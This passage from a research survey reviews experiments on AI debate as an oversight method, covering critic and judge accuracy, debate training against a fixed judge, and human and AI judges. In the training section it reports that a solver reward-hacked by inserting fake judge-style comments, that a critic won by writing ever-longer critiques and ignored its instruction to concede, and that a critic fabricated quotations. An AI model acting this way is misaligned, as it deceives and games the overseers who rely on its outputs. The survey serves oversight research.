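| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant, and the first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge or slightly worse. The judges in those two pairs also tended to summarize what the critic said instead of testing it.

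These results fit the formula for the 20-step argument, which multiplies the challenger's skill by the judge's accuracy. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, so the critic's score seems to have limited the judge's. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the critics with the largest advantage also came from the most capable pairs. Elasky and colleagues therefore present the condition as a hypothesis and recommend measuring whether the critic beats the judge before using debate.

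The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. Adding rebuttals changed few verdicts. In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw the rebuttals agreed with judges who did not in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to one-step judging, although the critic could raise several objections and the judge could read the entire solution.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

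A judge that does well with untrained debaters may do badly once they have learned what wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker judge model that stayed the same throughout. A model trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. In terms of persuasion rules, the speaker is finding its best reply to the judge's rule.

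Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained these comments by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and each side received a higher reward when the judge ruled against the other. The judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a solver trained on the correct answers. The gain over training without a critic is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more when nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

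In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge found persuasive, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50–150 words. They believe that, with current models, debate training will usually teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. Even with the limits, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training, although it had been instructed to confirm correct solutions. Instructions alone will therefore not produce the challenger that stays silent when it finds no flaw.

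When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. A simple program could catch this by comparing each quotation with the original, much as in the experiments with hidden passages. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable, although it had not helped the stronger one. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their debaters, so they could not measure any effect on training.

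A mathematical error did not automatically settle these debates, because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and a solver can reach the right answer through a faulty step. A judge who finds an error may therefore have to work out the answer himself, which removes most of the advantage of checking a single step. A designer who wants one false step to be decisive should ask the judge whether the argument is valid, and accept that the judge will reject some correct answers.

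### Debates with human judges

One checked step may not be enough to change the beliefs people hold before a debate starts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

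Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not statistically significant. Debate corrected mistaken beliefs, but the judges were still not very accurate. The debate group's percentages correspond to 92 people, too few to show that their final accuracy was better than chance. Consultancy was also a weak comparison, because the consultant had to argue for the false statement half the time.

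*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found a similar pattern when people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percent with debate and fell by 1.3 percent with consultancy. After debate, AI judges with assigned personas were 78.5 percent accurate, compared with 70.1 percent for people.

Carro and colleagues found less consistent results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A designer therefore cannot assume that a judge who is accurate alone will stay accurate after hearing both sides.

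Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges and giving more weight to the better ones. In the 20-step example, a majority vote of three judges on the same step would reduce the error probability from 0.14 to about 0.075 if their mistakes were independent. Carro and colleagues tested voting by regrouping the judgments from their human experiments. Groups were right 62.5 percent of the time after debate, or 65.3 percent when more confident judges were given more weight, and discussion among the judges added no improvement. Individual judges were right 61.3 percent of the time, so most of the improvement over their initial beliefs came from the debate rather than the vote.

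A judge's confidence was more informative. Human judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74 percent of the time. A designer could act on those verdicts and send the others for a fuller check.

### How much rests on the challenger

On one reading, these models and experiments support one-step judging. If the argument has 1,000 steps instead of 20, a random check leaves the error probability at 0.4995, but a challenger that still finds 90 percent of flaws keeps it at 0.05, and the judge does no more work than before. The finding by Elasky and colleagues that a single critique was enough also supports this reading.

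On a more sceptical reading, the check itself provides almost no evidence. If a random step in the longer argument is found to be true, the probability that the whole argument is sound rises only from 50 to 50.025 percent. Nearly all the judge's confidence has to come from knowing that a capable opponent chose the step. Longer arguments may also make flaws harder to find, as the obfuscated arguments problem shows, so the challenger's success rate may fall below 90 percent.

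The text experiments support the sceptical reading more directly, because debate did not help when the critic was no better than the judge. But they are weaker evidence for one-step judging, because the judges could read whole exchanges. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models would need as little reading by the judge as its theorems allow.

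Before relying on a challenger, a designer could insert known mistakes into sound arguments and count how many the challenger finds. If it found 90 out of 100, its true success rate on such mistakes would probably be between 83 and 94 percent. With an accurate judge and equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments, the error probability would be between about 3 and 9 percent. The real error probability is likely to be higher, because a speaker trained against the same challenger may hide its flaws better than the designer did.
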